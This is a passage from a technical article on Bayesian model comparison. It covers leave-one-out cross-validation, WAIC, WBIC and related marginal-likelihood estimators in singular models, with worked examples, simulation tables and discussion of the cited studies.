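A more serious problem is that the rescaling requires $L_n(\theta_0)$, the best parameter's loss on the sample. Watanabe knew this value because he had simulated the data, but an analyst with real data does not. The term cancels when all the models being compared contain the true distribution. Otherwise, the analyst can compare only the unscaled scores, which rank the models by how well they would predict after half as many observations. A larger model would then need a gain in fit of $2\Delta\lambda/n$ per observation instead of $\Delta\lambda/n$. The method also did not help choose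 a prior for the quadratic regression, where its root square error for the hyperparameter $b$ was 1.22, against 0.85 for LOO.

### Importance sampling and influential observations

The harmonic-mean identity gives a way to compute LOO from one set of draws. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, write it as

$$p(X_i\mid X^n\setminus X_i)\approx\frac{1}{\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S\frac1{p(X_i\mid\theta_s)}}.$$

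This is importance sampling, which reweights draws from one distribution so that they represent another. Each draw is weighted by $1/p(X_i\mid\theta_s)$, so the draws that fit $X_i$ worst count most. If $X_i$ strongly influences the posterior, the parameters that would be plausible without it are rare among the draws. One or two of them can then dominate the sum, and the variance of the weights can be infinite. Singular models carry an additional risk because the set of best parameters may extend to infinity, so Watanabe restricts the theory to a bounded parameter region.

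Pareto-smoothed importance sampling stabilizes the estimate. For each observation, it fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest 20% of the weights. It then replaces those weights with the values the fitted distribution predicts for their ranks, and caps any that remain extremely large. The fitted shape parameter $\hat k$ indicates whether the estimate is reliable. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), estimates are useful in practice for $\hat k$ up to about 0.7 and unreliable above that, although the raw weights have infinite variance from 0.5 upward. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* uses a stricter threshold when the number of draws $S$ is small, $1-1/\log_{10}S$, which is 0.67 for $S = 1{,}000$.

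If only a few observations exceed the threshold, the analyst can refit the model, leaving out each one in turn. If many do, Vehtari and colleagues recommend splitting the data into about ten parts and leaving out one part at a time. More draws do not always help. In a logistic regression of leukemia survival, one patient's $\hat k$ stayed above 1, so the estimate would never converge. A high $\hat k$ may also mean that the observation is very unlikely under the model. For 21 days of data from a chemical plant, replacing normal errors with a heavier-tailed distribution lowered the high $\hat k$ and made the estimate more accurate.

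WAIC has a cruder warning sign. Vehtari and colleagues found in simulations that it becomes unreliable if the log-likelihood variance of any observation exceeds 0.4, as it does for $X_3$ in the table. They tested both methods on estimated effects from eight schools, rescaling the estimates to make the schools more or less alike. WAIC and the LOO approximations agreed with exact LOO when the schools were similar. As the schools became very different, each school's effect depended almost entirely on its own observation, and all the approximations eventually failed, though the Pareto-smoothed version was the most robust.

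### Fixed inputs

In regression, WAIC and LOO may differ because they estimate different losses. LOO tests predictions at inputs left out of the training data, which is the right test if the inputs are a random sample and future ones will be too. But an experimenter may have chosen the inputs and want predictions at those same values. Watanabe (2022) points out that WAIC, unlike LOO, can estimate the loss for those predictions.

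Linear regression with known noise and a flat prior shows how large the difference can be. An observation's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much its own outcome determines the fitted value at its input. For each leverage, the table gives how much the observation's training loss falls short, on average, of the loss on a new outcome at the same input, and how much WAIC and exact LOO add to the training loss.

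| Leverage | Correction needed at the same input | WAIC | LOO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

The choice between LOO and WAIC hardly matters at low leverage. At a leverage of 0.9, LOO adds almost three times the correction needed for prediction at the same input, because the model has to extrapolate when the observation is left out. WAIC adds a smaller correction, which is nearly correct for fixed inputs but too low to approximate LOO.

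### Dependent data and the choice of what to leave out

Dependence between observations causes a similar problem. In a daily temperature series, LOO predicts Tuesday from Monday and Wednesday, which is much easier than forecasting next week. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) describes this as testing interpolation instead of prediction. Its authors, Liu and Rue, remove a group of related observations along with the one being predicted. *Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023) describes software that uses posterior correlations to choose the group, removing the data points most informative about the target. For time series, an analyst can instead leave out everything after a given date.

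With grouped data, the analyst must choose explicitly whether to leave out single observations or whole groups. Suppose a model gives each school its own effect, and the analyst wants to know whether school funding helps to predict test scores. Leaving out one student at a time tests predictions for new students at the same schools, while leaving out a whole school at a time tests predictions for new schools.

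Leaving out one student at a time can give a very different answer from leaving out one school at a time. Suppose there are ten schools with 20 students each. The noise in individual scores has variance 1, and the school effects also have variance 1, of which funding explains three quarters. All of these quantities are known. When the analyst leaves out one student, the other 19 scores are enough to estimate the school's effect accurately, so funding improves the expected log score by only 0.003 nats per student, or 0.6 nats in total. If the analyst leaves out a whole school, funding is the only information about its effect, and the improvement is 0.63 nats per school, or 6.3 nats in total.

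Software often makes this choice without notifying the user. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh, 2018) distinguishes two likelihoods for models with latent variables, which are unobserved quantities such as the school effects. The conditional likelihood treats each group's latent variable as a known parameter, and WAIC computed from it corresponds to leaving out one observation. The marginal likelihood in this sense averages over the latent variables but not over the other parameters, so it is not the evidence. WAIC computed from it corresponds to leaving out a whole group. Users of BUGS, JAGS and Stan typically get the conditional version, while blavaan and Mplus use the marginal one. In two psychometric examples with real data, the two versions led to very different conclusions.

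Merkle and colleagues recommend the marginal version by default, because researchers usually want to generalize beyond the groups they observed. They also find no justification for the conditional version when each group has only one observation. Mixture models are similar because each observation has its own unobserved component label. The WAIC theory above applies to the likelihood that sums over those labels.

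Leaving out whole groups is harder to compute. The posterior for a school's effect is narrow when the school's data are included, but as wide as the distribution of effects across schools when they are left out, so ordinary importance sampling often fails. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* compares 11 methods and finds that averaging over the group's own parameters before computing the weights makes importance sampling much more reliable. A Laplace approximation to this average was often the most efficient but could be biased. Bridge sampling was more accurate but slower. Even refitting the model without each group could give unreliable results if the analyst then averaged over the group's parameters using simple random draws.

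The evidence doesn't require this choice, because it is the probability of the whole dataset. In the school example, it favors the model with funding by 6.3 nats on average, the same as cross-validation that leaves out whole schools. An analyst who left out one student at a time would find that the evidence strongly favors one model while cross-validation barely separates them, and could mistake this for a conflict between the two scores.

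## Estimating the marginal likelihood by sampling: WBIC and its rivals

Draws from one posterior are enough to estimate LOO because removing a single observation usually changes the posterior very little. The marginal likelihood obeys the same identity with all $n$ observations removed, which turns the posterior back into the prior:

$$\frac1{p(X^n)}=\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\frac1{p(X^n\mid\theta)}\right].$$

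Estimating the right-hand side from posterior draws gives the harmonic mean estimator. It rarely works, because most of the average comes from badly fitting parameters, which posterior draws almost never include. De, Farzad and colleagues (2025) note in *Likelihood Level Adapted Estimation of Marginal Likelihood for Bayesian Model Selection* that the estimator's variance may be infinite. More reliable methods move from the prior to the posterior in small steps.

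### Thermodynamic integration

Raising the likelihood to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1 gives a tempered posterior, with density proportional to $\varphi(\theta)e^{-\beta nL_n(\theta)}$. The power $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta=0$ the tempered posterior is the prior, and at $\beta=1$ it is the ordinary posterior. Let

$$F_n(\beta)=-\log\int\varphi(\theta)\,e^{-\beta nL_n(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

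Then $F_n(0)=0$, because a proper prior integrates to 1, and $F_n(1)$ is the free energy. The derivative of $F_n(\beta)$ is $\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(\theta)]$, the average total loss under the tempered posterior, so

$$F_n=\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(\theta)]\,d\beta.$$

*Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) traces thermodynamic integration to work in statistical physics from 1935. The method requires a proper prior but not an identifiable model or an invertible Hessian.

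Singular learning theory also gives the shape of the integrand. Tempering the likelihood has roughly the effect of reducing the sample from $n$ observations to $\beta n$, so $F_n(\beta)\approx\beta nL_n(\theta_0)+\lambda\log(\beta n)$. Differentiating gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(\theta)]\approx nL_n(\theta_0)+\frac\lambda\beta.$$

The approximation holds when $\beta n$ is large. The area under $\lambda/\beta$ between $1/n$ and 1 is $\lambda\log n$, the familiar penalty. Half of that area lies below $\beta=n^{-1/2}$, which is 0.032 at 1,000 observations. A numerical calculation therefore needs many values of $\beta$ near 0, which corresponds to the prior. In one experiment, Friel and colleagues used $\beta_j=(j/40)^5$, which puts half of the 40 steps below about 0.031.

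### WBIC

A single temperature would be enough if we knew which one to use. The derivative of the average loss with respect to $\beta$ is minus the variance of the total loss, so the average loss falls steadily as $\beta$ rises. At exactly one inverse temperature $\beta^*$ it must equal its own average over the interval, which is the free energy. Setting $\lambda/\beta$ equal to $\lambda\log n$ gives $\beta^*\approx1/\log n$, and $\lambda$ cancels. Watanabe therefore defined

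$$\mathrm{WBIC}=\mathbb{E}_{1/\log n}[nL_n(\theta)].$$

At 1,000 observations, the analyst runs one sampler at $\beta=0.145$ and averages the total loss of the draws. Neither $\lambda$ nor the true distribution appears in the calculation. Watanabe proved that under the conditions of the free-energy theorem

$$\mathrm{WBIC}=nL_n(\theta_0)+\lambda\log n+U_n\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\log n}2}+O_p(1),$$

where $U_n$ is a random variable with mean zero, and with variance below 1 if the true distribution is realizable. In regular models $U_n$ is zero and WBIC approaches BIC.

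We can compute WBIC for the product model and the identified model of the mean, again with uniform priors and a sample mean of exactly 0. All penalties are in nats.

| Observations | Product model, exact | Product model, WBIC | Identified model, exact | Identified model, WBIC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 2.08 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 | 2.35 | 3.23 | 3.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.66 | 5.80 | 6.68 | 6.91 |

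WBIC is much more accurate than BIC with two parameters, which gives 6.91 at 1,000 observations. But its error for the product model slowly increases with sample size, because WBIC does not reproduce the $\log\log n$ term that comes from the multiplicity. Over these sample sizes, the exact advantage of the product model rises from 1.1 to 2.0 nats, while the WBIC estimate stays at about 1.1.

The random term $U_n$ is zero in both models because changing the sign of $a$ changes the sign of the mean, so every small departure from the truth has a mirror image. A normal mixture with one component too many lacks this symmetry. If both components have variance 1, separating them can only widen the distribution, so an unusually spread-out sample shifts WBIC. With $\lambda=\frac34$ and 1,000 observations, the standard deviation of this error is at most 1.6 nats by the theorem.

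WBIC cannot reliably separate models whose log evidence differs by less than its error, which is a serious limit in large models. If two models have $\lambda$ of about 24 and differ in $\lambda$ by $\frac12$, the difference in penalty exceeds the largest standard deviation the theorem allows only when $\log n$ is above 48. Errors in similar models partly cancel, so the error in their difference is usually smaller, but the theorem does not quantify the reduction.

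### WBIC and the prior

WBIC also leaves out most of the prior's effect. One example is a normal model with known variance 1 and a normal prior on its mean, centered on the sample mean with variance $v$. With $n=1{,}000$ observations and $v=1$, the exact penalty is 3.45 nats and WBIC gives 3.43. With $v=10{,}000$, the exact penalty rises to 8.06 nats, but WBIC gives only 3.45. The correct inverse temperature in this model is close to $1/\log(nv)$, which is 0.062 for the wide prior, less than half the value WBIC uses.

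An analyst who thinks vague priors should not count against a model may welcome this, but the result is no longer the marginal likelihood under the stated prior. In cases like the straight-line simulation, where a vague prior made the evidence favor the constant model, WBIC would hide the conflict with cross-validation.

Friel and colleagues found the same pattern in data. They compared two models of the strength of 42 pine specimens, one using density as the predictor and the other using density adjusted for resin. WBIC overstated the log evidence by 1.8 nats for one model and 1.9 for the other. These errors nearly canceled in the Bayes factor, which WBIC estimated at about 4,470, compared with an exact value of 4,554. WBIC also tended to overstate the log evidence of a three-component mixture, relative to full thermodynamic integration. The true distribution had three well-separated components,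 so this test provides little evidence about overfitted mixtures.

### The matrix factorization test

Watanabe tested WBIC on the 8 by 8 matrix factorization with 200 observations and a true rank of 2. He divided each estimate of the free energy by $n$ and subtracted the true distribution's loss on the same sample.

| | Fitted rank 2 | Fitted rank 6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asymptotic value | 0.30 | 0.48 |
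| WBIC | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| BIC | 0.30 | 0.64 |

WBIC stayed close to the asymptotic value at both ranks, while BIC was much too high at rank 6. However, the asymptotic value, $nL_n(\hat\theta)+\lambda\log n$, is not the exact free energy. It uses the maximized fit, which at rank 6 is about 31 nats better than the true parameter's. If we instead use the true parameter's loss, as the free-energy theorem does, the leading terms give $24\log200/200=0.64$, the same as BIC. BIC matches only because its excess penalty happens to offset the overfitting, which shows how large the supposedly minor terms are at this sample size.

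The prior matters even more here. Every entry of $A$ and $B$ had a prior standard deviation of 10, so entries of $AB$ were typically around 245 in size under the rank-6 prior, while the true entries were 0 or 1. We can integrate over $B$ exactly and then use standard results on random matrices to average over $A$. On the scale of the table, this gives an average free energy of about 0.64 at rank 2 and at least 1.35 at rank 6. The exact evidence therefore favors rank 2 by at least 140 nats, compared with 68 under BIC and 36 under WBIC. All three give the right rank, but the BIC difference is closer to the exact one than the WBIC difference is.

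The same problem affects the disagreement window worked out earlier for the same experiment, because its thresholds used only the leading terms. With priors this wide, the larger model would need a gain of at least 0.7 nats per observation, rather than 0.265, to win on evidence, so evidence and LOO would disagree over a much wider range.

### When the tempered posterior sits in the wrong region

A posterior at inverse temperature $1/\log n$ resembles the posterior from only $n/\log n$ observations. This is a problem if the posterior moves between regions as data accumulate, because the tempered posterior moves later. In the earlier example, a simple region had an excess loss of 0.01 and $\lambda=2$, and an exact region had $\lambda=10$. The ordinary posterior moved to the exact region at about 7,100 observations. The tempered posterior moves only when $n/\log n$ reaches 7,100, which takes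 about 80,000 observations.

In between, WBIC measures the wrong region. At 20,000 observations the leading terms of the free energy give a penalty of 99 nats, but WBIC gives $200+2\log n$, or 220. Just before 80,000 observations the error is about 700 nats. The theorem still holds in the limit, but an analyst could not detect the error from the WBIC run alone. At 20,000 observations the change of region happens near $\beta=0.36$, and full thermodynamic integration would include it if the sampler can cross between the regions there.

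### Estimating the learning coefficient

The same sampler run gives an estimate of $\lambda$. If the average total loss is $nL_n(\theta_0)+\lambda/\beta$, its derivative is $-\lambda/\beta^2$. The derivative is also minus the variance of the total loss. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, therefore proposed

$$\hat\lambda=\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta[nL_n(\theta)],\qquad\beta=\frac1{\log n},$$

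and proved that its error is of order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, $\beta$ times the excess loss behaves like half a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom, whose variance is $\frac d2$, as it should be.

Imai tested the estimator on 1,000 simulated datasets from a standard normal distribution, fitted with a two-component mixture for which $\lambda=0.75$. The average estimate was 0.835 at 50 observations and 0.764 at 1,000. The standard deviation stayed near 0.14 at both sizes, which at 1,000 observations is an error of about one nat in $\lambda\log n$. An earlier method by Watanabe, which compares average losses at two temperatures, did about as well when the temperatures were suitably spaced, but it requires a second run. When they were too close together, its standard deviation was 0.89.

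Averaging $\hat\lambda$ over many simulated samples reduces the noise much faster than making each sample larger, but an analyst with only one real dataset cannot do this. Imai uses such averages to supply coefficients to sBIC when no formula exists.

### Getting WAIC from the WBIC run

WAIC normally requires draws at $\beta=1$, so computing both criteria takes two runs. Hayashi and colleagues looked for a way to use only one. They derived

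$$n\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WAIC}]=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WBIC}]-\lambda(\log n-1)+\nu_n+o(1),$$

where $\nu_n$ is the singular fluctuation at inverse temperature $1/\log n$. It equals $\beta/2$ times the expected functional variance at that temperature, up to a vanishing error. The equation follows from two expansions. On average, WBIC is about $nL(\theta_0)+\lambda\log n-\nu_n$, and $n$ times WAIC is about $nL(\theta_0)+\lambda$.

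The first expansion also suggests a correction. According to Hayashi and colleagues, *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) adds the singular fluctuation $\nu_n$ to WBIC so that it no longer underestimates the free energy by that amount. This does not restore the missing effect of a vague prior, because $\nu_n$ is about $\frac d2$ in a regular model however wide the prior is.

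To make the equation computable, Hayashi and colleagues replace $\lambda$ with Imai's estimate and $\nu_n$ with half the measured functional variance divided by $\log n$. The stated remainder then grows from $o(1)$ to $O(\sqrt{\log n})$ on the scale of $n$ times the loss. This is too coarse for many predictive comparisons, because one unnecessary regular parameter adds only 0.5 nats on this scale, while $\sqrt{\log n}$ is 2.6 at 1,000 observations.

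The rank-6 matrix factorization shows where the method loses precision. WBIC is about 98 nats above the true distribution's loss, the second term subtracts 103, and $\nu_n$ adds about 29, leaving 24. An error of 1 in $\hat\lambda$ changes this estimate by 4.3 nats, while the predictive difference between ranks 2 and 6 is only 10 nats. The error may be smaller than the bound, particularly if $U_n$ is zero, but Hayashi and colleagues report no numerical experiments. Most analysts need the ordinary posterior for prediction, so they would save little by avoiding it.

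### Using many temperatures or likelihood levels

Other estimators target the exact evidence, including the prior's contribution and the $\log\log n$ term. None of them requires a regular model.

Annealed importance sampling starts with many draws from the prior and moves each one through a series of increasing inverse temperatures $\beta$. Whenever $\beta$ increases by $\Delta$, the algorithm multiplies the draw's weight by $p(X^n\mid\theta)^\Delta$. The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the same weights, but occasionally discards draws with low weights and duplicates those with high weights, to spend computing time on the useful ones.

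Bridge sampling compares the posterior with a distribution $g$ whose density is known exactly, such as a normal distribution fitted to the draws. For any suitable function $h$,

$$p(X^n)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_g[h(\theta)\,\varphi(\theta)\,p(X^n\mid\theta)]}{\mathbb{E}_\theta[h(\theta)\,g(\theta)]}.$$

The method is accurate if $g$ and the posterior overlap well. A normal distribution overlaps poorly with a posterior shaped like a cross or a long curved ridge, so the choice of $g$ needs care in singular models.

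Nested sampling works with likelihood levels instead of temperatures. Let $\ell(v)$ be the likelihood value exceeded by a fraction $v$ of the prior mass. The marginal likelihood is then a one-dimensional integral, $\int_0^1\ell(v)\,dv$. The algorithm keeps $N$ points, repeatedly removes the one with the lowest likelihood, and replaces it with a prior draw of higher likelihood. Each step reduces the remaining prior mass by a factor of about $e^{-1/N}$. Since $\lambda$ measures how quickly the prior mass near the best parameters shrinks, the region where the posterior lies has prior mass of roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, and the algorithm needs roughly $N\lambda\log n$ steps to reach it.

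De and colleagues use the same integral but choose the likelihood levels adaptively and sum the pieces with a quadrature rule. They estimate the prior mass at each level by importance sampling, stratified sampling of the parameter space, or Markov chains. Stratified sampling was the most accurate and efficient in their low-dimensional examples. In a heat-conduction problem with 100 parameters, the Markov chain version did better than MultiNest, a popular version of nested sampling that encloses the points in ellipsoids, which could not explore the space efficiently. Their examples come from engineering and do not test overfitted singular models.

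Friel and colleagues compared several estimators on a logistic regression for diabetes in 532 Pima women. Model 1 had four predictors, and model 2 added age. Each coefficient had a prior variance of 100. A long run of a sampler that jumps between the models gave a reference Bayes factor of 13.96 in favor of model 1.

| Method | Log evidence, model 1 | Log evidence, model 2 | Average Bayes factor | Relative time |
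|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Laplace approximation | −257.3 | −259.9 | 13.9 | 1 |
| Chib and Jeliazkov's method | −257.2 | −259.9 | 13.9 | 44 |
| Annealed importance sampling | −257.3 | −260.4 | 34.0 | 194 |
| Thermodynamic integration | −260.9 | −264.1 | 23.8 | 184 |
| Nested sampling | −256.6 | −261.0 | 75.2 | 808 |
| Harmonic mean | −279.5 | −285.4 | 487.7 | 108 |
| WBIC | −251.5 | −253.5 | 9.3 | 17 |

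This model is regular, so the Laplace approximation is very accurate. Thermodynamic integration is almost 4 nats too low because the average loss follows a convex curve like $\lambda/\beta$, and joining points on that curve with straight lines overestimates the area under it. A correction that uses the variance of the loss at each temperature reduces this error without extra sampling. The harmonic mean is wrong by more than 20 nats, yet its standard error across 20 runs was only about 0.6, so repeating the calculation would not have revealed the problem. WBIC overstates both log evidences by about 6 nats, as expected with a vague prior.

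In a second test on these data, WBIC and most of its rivals agreed to two decimal places. Friel and colleagues called the prior a unit information prior, one that carries as much information as a single observation. But the covariance matrix they print is so small that the prior carries more information than 500 copies of the dataset. Such a prior fixes the parameters almost completely, so the likelihood barely varies and nearly any temperature gives the right answer.

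### Samplers that miss part of the posterior

All of these methods can fail if the sampler does not reach every important region. The best-known case concerns a method that Siddhartha Chib published in 1995. It rearranges Bayes' theorem at a single parameter value $\theta^\circ$:

$$p(X^n)=\frac{\varphi(\theta^\circ)\,p(X^n\mid\theta^\circ)}{p(\theta^\circ\mid X^n)}.$$

Only the posterior density in the denominator needs estimating, and Chib estimated it from the sampler's output. Radford Neal pointed out in 1999 that this gives the wrong answer for mixtures. A typical sampler stays near one of the $K!$ equal peaks, so the estimated log evidence is too low by $\log K!$, the same error as in the one-mode Laplace approximation. Multiplying the evidence estimate by $K!$ corrects the error only if the sampler never changes labels. Averaging the estimated density over all relabelings of $\theta^\circ$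 works whether or not the labels change.

WBIC is less sensitive to this problem because relabeled copies have identical losses, so the average loss is the same whether the sampler visits one copy or all of them. For the same reason, WBIC omits the $\log K!$ that the copies contribute to the exact log evidence. Missing a region that represents different distributions is more serious, because it changes the average loss.

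Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, address posteriors with several peaks. They find every local minimum of the loss, place a normal distribution at each one, and use the weighted mixture as a proposal for importance sampling. They prove that the mixture approaches the posterior at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ and that the effective number of draws approaches the actual number. Averaging the unnormalized importance weights also gives an estimate of the evidence. The method would handle relabeled copies and distinct solutions, if the analyst can find them all. But the proofs require finitely many minima and a positive definite Hessian at each, so they do not cover the hyperbola or the cross in the product model.

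In very large models the sampler may not reach equilibrium at any temperature. *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (Ohzeki, 2026) proposes a version of WBIC for this case but contains no experiments. It treats the distribution of parameters after a limited amount of computation as if it were the posterior for some effective loss, with its own learning coefficient. The resulting criterion describes a model together with a training procedure, so it does not estimate the model's marginal likelihood. The effective loss depends on the probability density of the algorithm's final parameters, which is rarely available. It is also defined only up to an additive constant, so comparing two models would require a rule for fixing that constant.

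### Variational free energy

Variational inference avoids sampling from the posterior by replacing it with the closest member $q$ of a simpler family, usually one that treats the parameters as independent. For any $q$,

$$F_n\le\mathbb{E}_q[nL_n(\theta)]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\varphi),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The smallest value of the right-hand side within the family is the variational free energy. It exceeds the exact free energy by the divergence from $q$ to the posterior. In regular models this gap usually settles to a constant. Watanabe notes that in singular models the variational free energy can differ from the exact one even asymptotically.

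For example, suppose the true mean in the product model is 0.2, so the posterior follows the hyperbola $ab=0.2$. If $a$ and $b$ are independent under $q$, then $q$ cannot follow this curve. It concentrates around one point instead, with a width of order $n^{-1/2}$ in both directions, so its penalty grows like $\log n$ rather than $\frac12\log n$. The identified model has only one parameter, so independence imposes no restriction and its variational free energy is exact. The table gives the penalties when the sample mean is also 0.2.

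| Observations | Identified model | Product model, exact | Product model, variational |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 3.23 | 2.75 | 4.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.68 | 6.21 | 11.75 |

The exact evidence favors the product model by about 0.5 nats at both sample sizes. The variational free energy favors the identified model, by 1.6 nats at 1,000 observations and 5.1 at a million, so the error grows with more data. When the true mean is 0, the variational penalty grows like $\frac12\log n$, because $q$ can concentrate where the arms of the cross meet. In that case, the penalty at 1,000 observations is 2.50 nats, compared with an exact value of 1.82. The error therefore depends on the true mean, which is unknown, so an analyst cannot remove it by subtracting a fixed correction for each model.

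## Using known learning coefficients: sBIC and the number of factors or components

WBIC estimates the complexity penalty by sampling. Where mathematicians have worked out a model's learning coefficient, an analyst could put it directly into a formula like BIC, but the coefficient depends on the true distribution. In the regression with five outcomes and three predictors, the rank-3 model's coefficient ranges from 4.5 to 7.5 depending on the true rank, which is what the analyst is trying to find.

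Estimating the true matrix first does not help, because a rank-3 model fitted to noisy data gives a matrix of rank exactly 3 even if the true rank is 0. The plug-in coefficient is therefore always 7.5, and the criterion reduces to BIC. Averaging the coefficient over the rank-3 model's posterior also gives 7.5, because matrices of lower rank have posterior probability zero.

### Averaging over the smaller models

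Drton and Plummer treat each smaller candidate as a possible location of the truth. Let $\lambda_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$ be the learning coefficient and multiplicity of model $i$ when the true distribution is a typical member of its submodel $j$. If the analyst knew that the truth lay in submodel $j$, the approximate evidence for model $i$ would be

$$Z_{ij}=p(X^n\mid\hat\theta_i)\,\frac{(\log n)^{m_{ij}-1}}{n^{\lambda_{ij}}}.$$

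The natural next step is to average $Z_{ij}$ over the submodels, weighting each by its posterior probability. But those weights depend on the evidence for every submodel, including model $i$ itself, which is what the analyst is trying to approximate. Drton and Plummer's solution is to use the approximations $Z_j$ as the weights too. With equal prior probabilities for the models, this gives one equation per model:

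$$Z_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}Z_{ij}Z_j}{\sum_{j\le i}Z_j},$$

where $j\le i$ means that model $j$ is contained in model $i$ or equal to it. They present these equations as a heuristic, not as a consequence of Bayes' theorem.

The equations can be solved from the smallest model up. The smallest model has no submodels but itself, so $Z_1=Z_{11}$, which is ordinary BIC. For each larger model, the only unknown is then $Z_i$, and clearing the fraction gives

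$$Z_i^2+b_iZ_i-c_i=0,\qquad b_i=-Z_{ii}+\sum_{j<i}Z_j,\qquad c_i=\sum_{j<i}Z_{ij}Z_j.$$

Since $c_i$ is positive, there is exactly one positive solution, $Z_i=\frac12\left(-b_i+\sqrt{b_i^2+4c_i}\right)$. On the free-energy scale, sBIC is $-\log Z_i$; Drton and Plummer use the opposite sign. In a regular model, all the $Z_{ij}$ are equal and sBIC reduces to BIC. In a singular model with a smooth positive prior, sBIC's penalty is never larger than the BIC penalty based on the model's dimension.

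### One component or two

Suppose there are 100 observations, and the choice is between a single normal distribution with unknown mean and a mixture of two, all with variance 1. The coefficients are $\lambda_{11}=\frac12$, $\lambda_{21}=\frac34$ and $\lambda_{22}=\frac32$, and every multiplicity is 1. Take the maximized likelihood of the single normal as the unit, and suppose that the second component raises the maximized log likelihood by 4 nats. Then

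$$Z_1=100^{-1/2}=0.1,\qquad Z_{21}=e^4\cdot100^{-3/4}=1.727,\qquad Z_{22}=e^4\cdot100^{-3/2}=0.0546.$$

This gives $b_2=0.0454$ and $c_2=0.1727$, so $Z_2=0.393$. sBIC therefore favors two components by 3.9 to 1. BIC uses $Z_{22}$ alone and favors one component by 1.8 to 1.

| Gain in log likelihood | sBIC penalty, two components | Odds for two components, sBIC | Odds for two components, BIC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
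| 1 | 3.88 | 0.56 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 4.93 | 3.9 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 5.74 | 12.9 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 6.79 | 247 | 220 |

sBIC's penalty rises with the gain, from close to $\frac34\log n=3.45$ toward BIC's $\frac32\log n=6.91$, because a better fit makes it less plausible that one component is enough. sBIC selects two components once the gain reaches 1.8 nats, roughly $\frac14\log n+\log2$, while BIC requires a gain of $\log n$, or 4.6 nats.

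### How close sBIC comes to the evidence

Drton and Plummer prove that sBIC is consistent under three conditions. The maximized likelihoods of any two true models must stay within a bounded factor of each other. This can fail for normal mixtures with unbounded means. The maximized likelihood of a false model must become exponentially smaller than that of a true model as $n$ grows. The complexity terms must increase with the size of the model and decrease when the truth is simpler. They also prove that, for a typical truth in the smallest true model, the difference between sBIC and the log evidence stays bounded as $n$ grows, for every true model. Dimension-based BIC lacks this property in singular models, and WBIC's error can grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$.

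The error in sBIC is bounded but can still be large, because the prior affects sBIC only through the learning coefficients. Widening the prior alone therefore does not change sBIC. In the 8 by 8 matrix factorization, where the priors are wide, sBIC would favor rank 2 over rank 6 by only about 36 nats, as WBIC does, while the exact evidence favors rank 2 by at least 140 nats.

A model's score also depends on which of its submodels are among the candidates. Removing a submodel changes the average, although the change is negligible if that submodel fits badly. The analyst also has to fit every submodel, which is a burden when there are too many candidates to search exhaustively.

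### Finding the rank of a regression

In their main simulation, Drton and Plummer generated regressions with 10 outcomes and 15 predictors. The true coefficient matrix had rank 5, and its five components had strengths (singular values) of 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. They ran 200 simulations at each sample size. With 300 observations, BIC selected rank 3 or 4 in almost every run, while sBIC found rank 5 in a large majority. With 1,000 observations, both found rank 5 in almost every run; BIC chose rank 4 twice, and sBIC chose rank 6 twice.

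The learning coefficients explain these results. Leaving out a component of strength $s$ lowers the log-likelihood by $s^2/2$ nats per observation, so at 300 observations the weakest component adds about 24 nats. Moving from rank 4 to rank 5 adds 16 dimensions, so BIC requires a gain of $8\log300=46$ nats. But if the true rank is 4, the learning coefficients of the two models are 42 and 45, and sBIC requires only about $3\log300+\log2=18$ nats. The second-weakest component adds 54 nats and BIC requires 51, which is why BIC's choice varied between ranks 3 and 4. At 1,000 observations, the weakest component adds 80 nats, more than the 55 that BIC then requires.

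WBIC's choices varied more from run to run. Drton and Plummer used the default prior in Watanabe's code and acknowledge that a prior suited to the problem would improve WBIC's results, so their comparison is little guide to how well WBIC can perform. Imai also found that sBIC outperformed WBIC in reduced-rank regression, at sample sizes of 10, 20 and 50.

### When only bounds are available

For many models, nobody knows the exact coefficients, but an upper bound is often easy to find. It is half the difference between the dimension of the model and the dimension of the set of best parameters. A mixture of two binomial distributions has three parameters. If the truth is a single binomial, the best parameters form line segments, so the bound is $(3-1)/2=1$. The exact value under a uniform prior is $\frac34$, and BIC uses $\frac32$. BIC is a version of sBIC that uses half the model's dimension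 as the bound.

sBIC remains consistent with bounds in place of coefficients, provided that they increase and decrease in the same way. It loses its guaranteed closeness to the evidence, because a bound that is too high leaves the penalty too large. Drton and Plummer tested two bounds on data from four equally common binomials with success probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Both versions of sBIC found all four components at smaller sample sizes than BIC did, and the tighter bound worked best.

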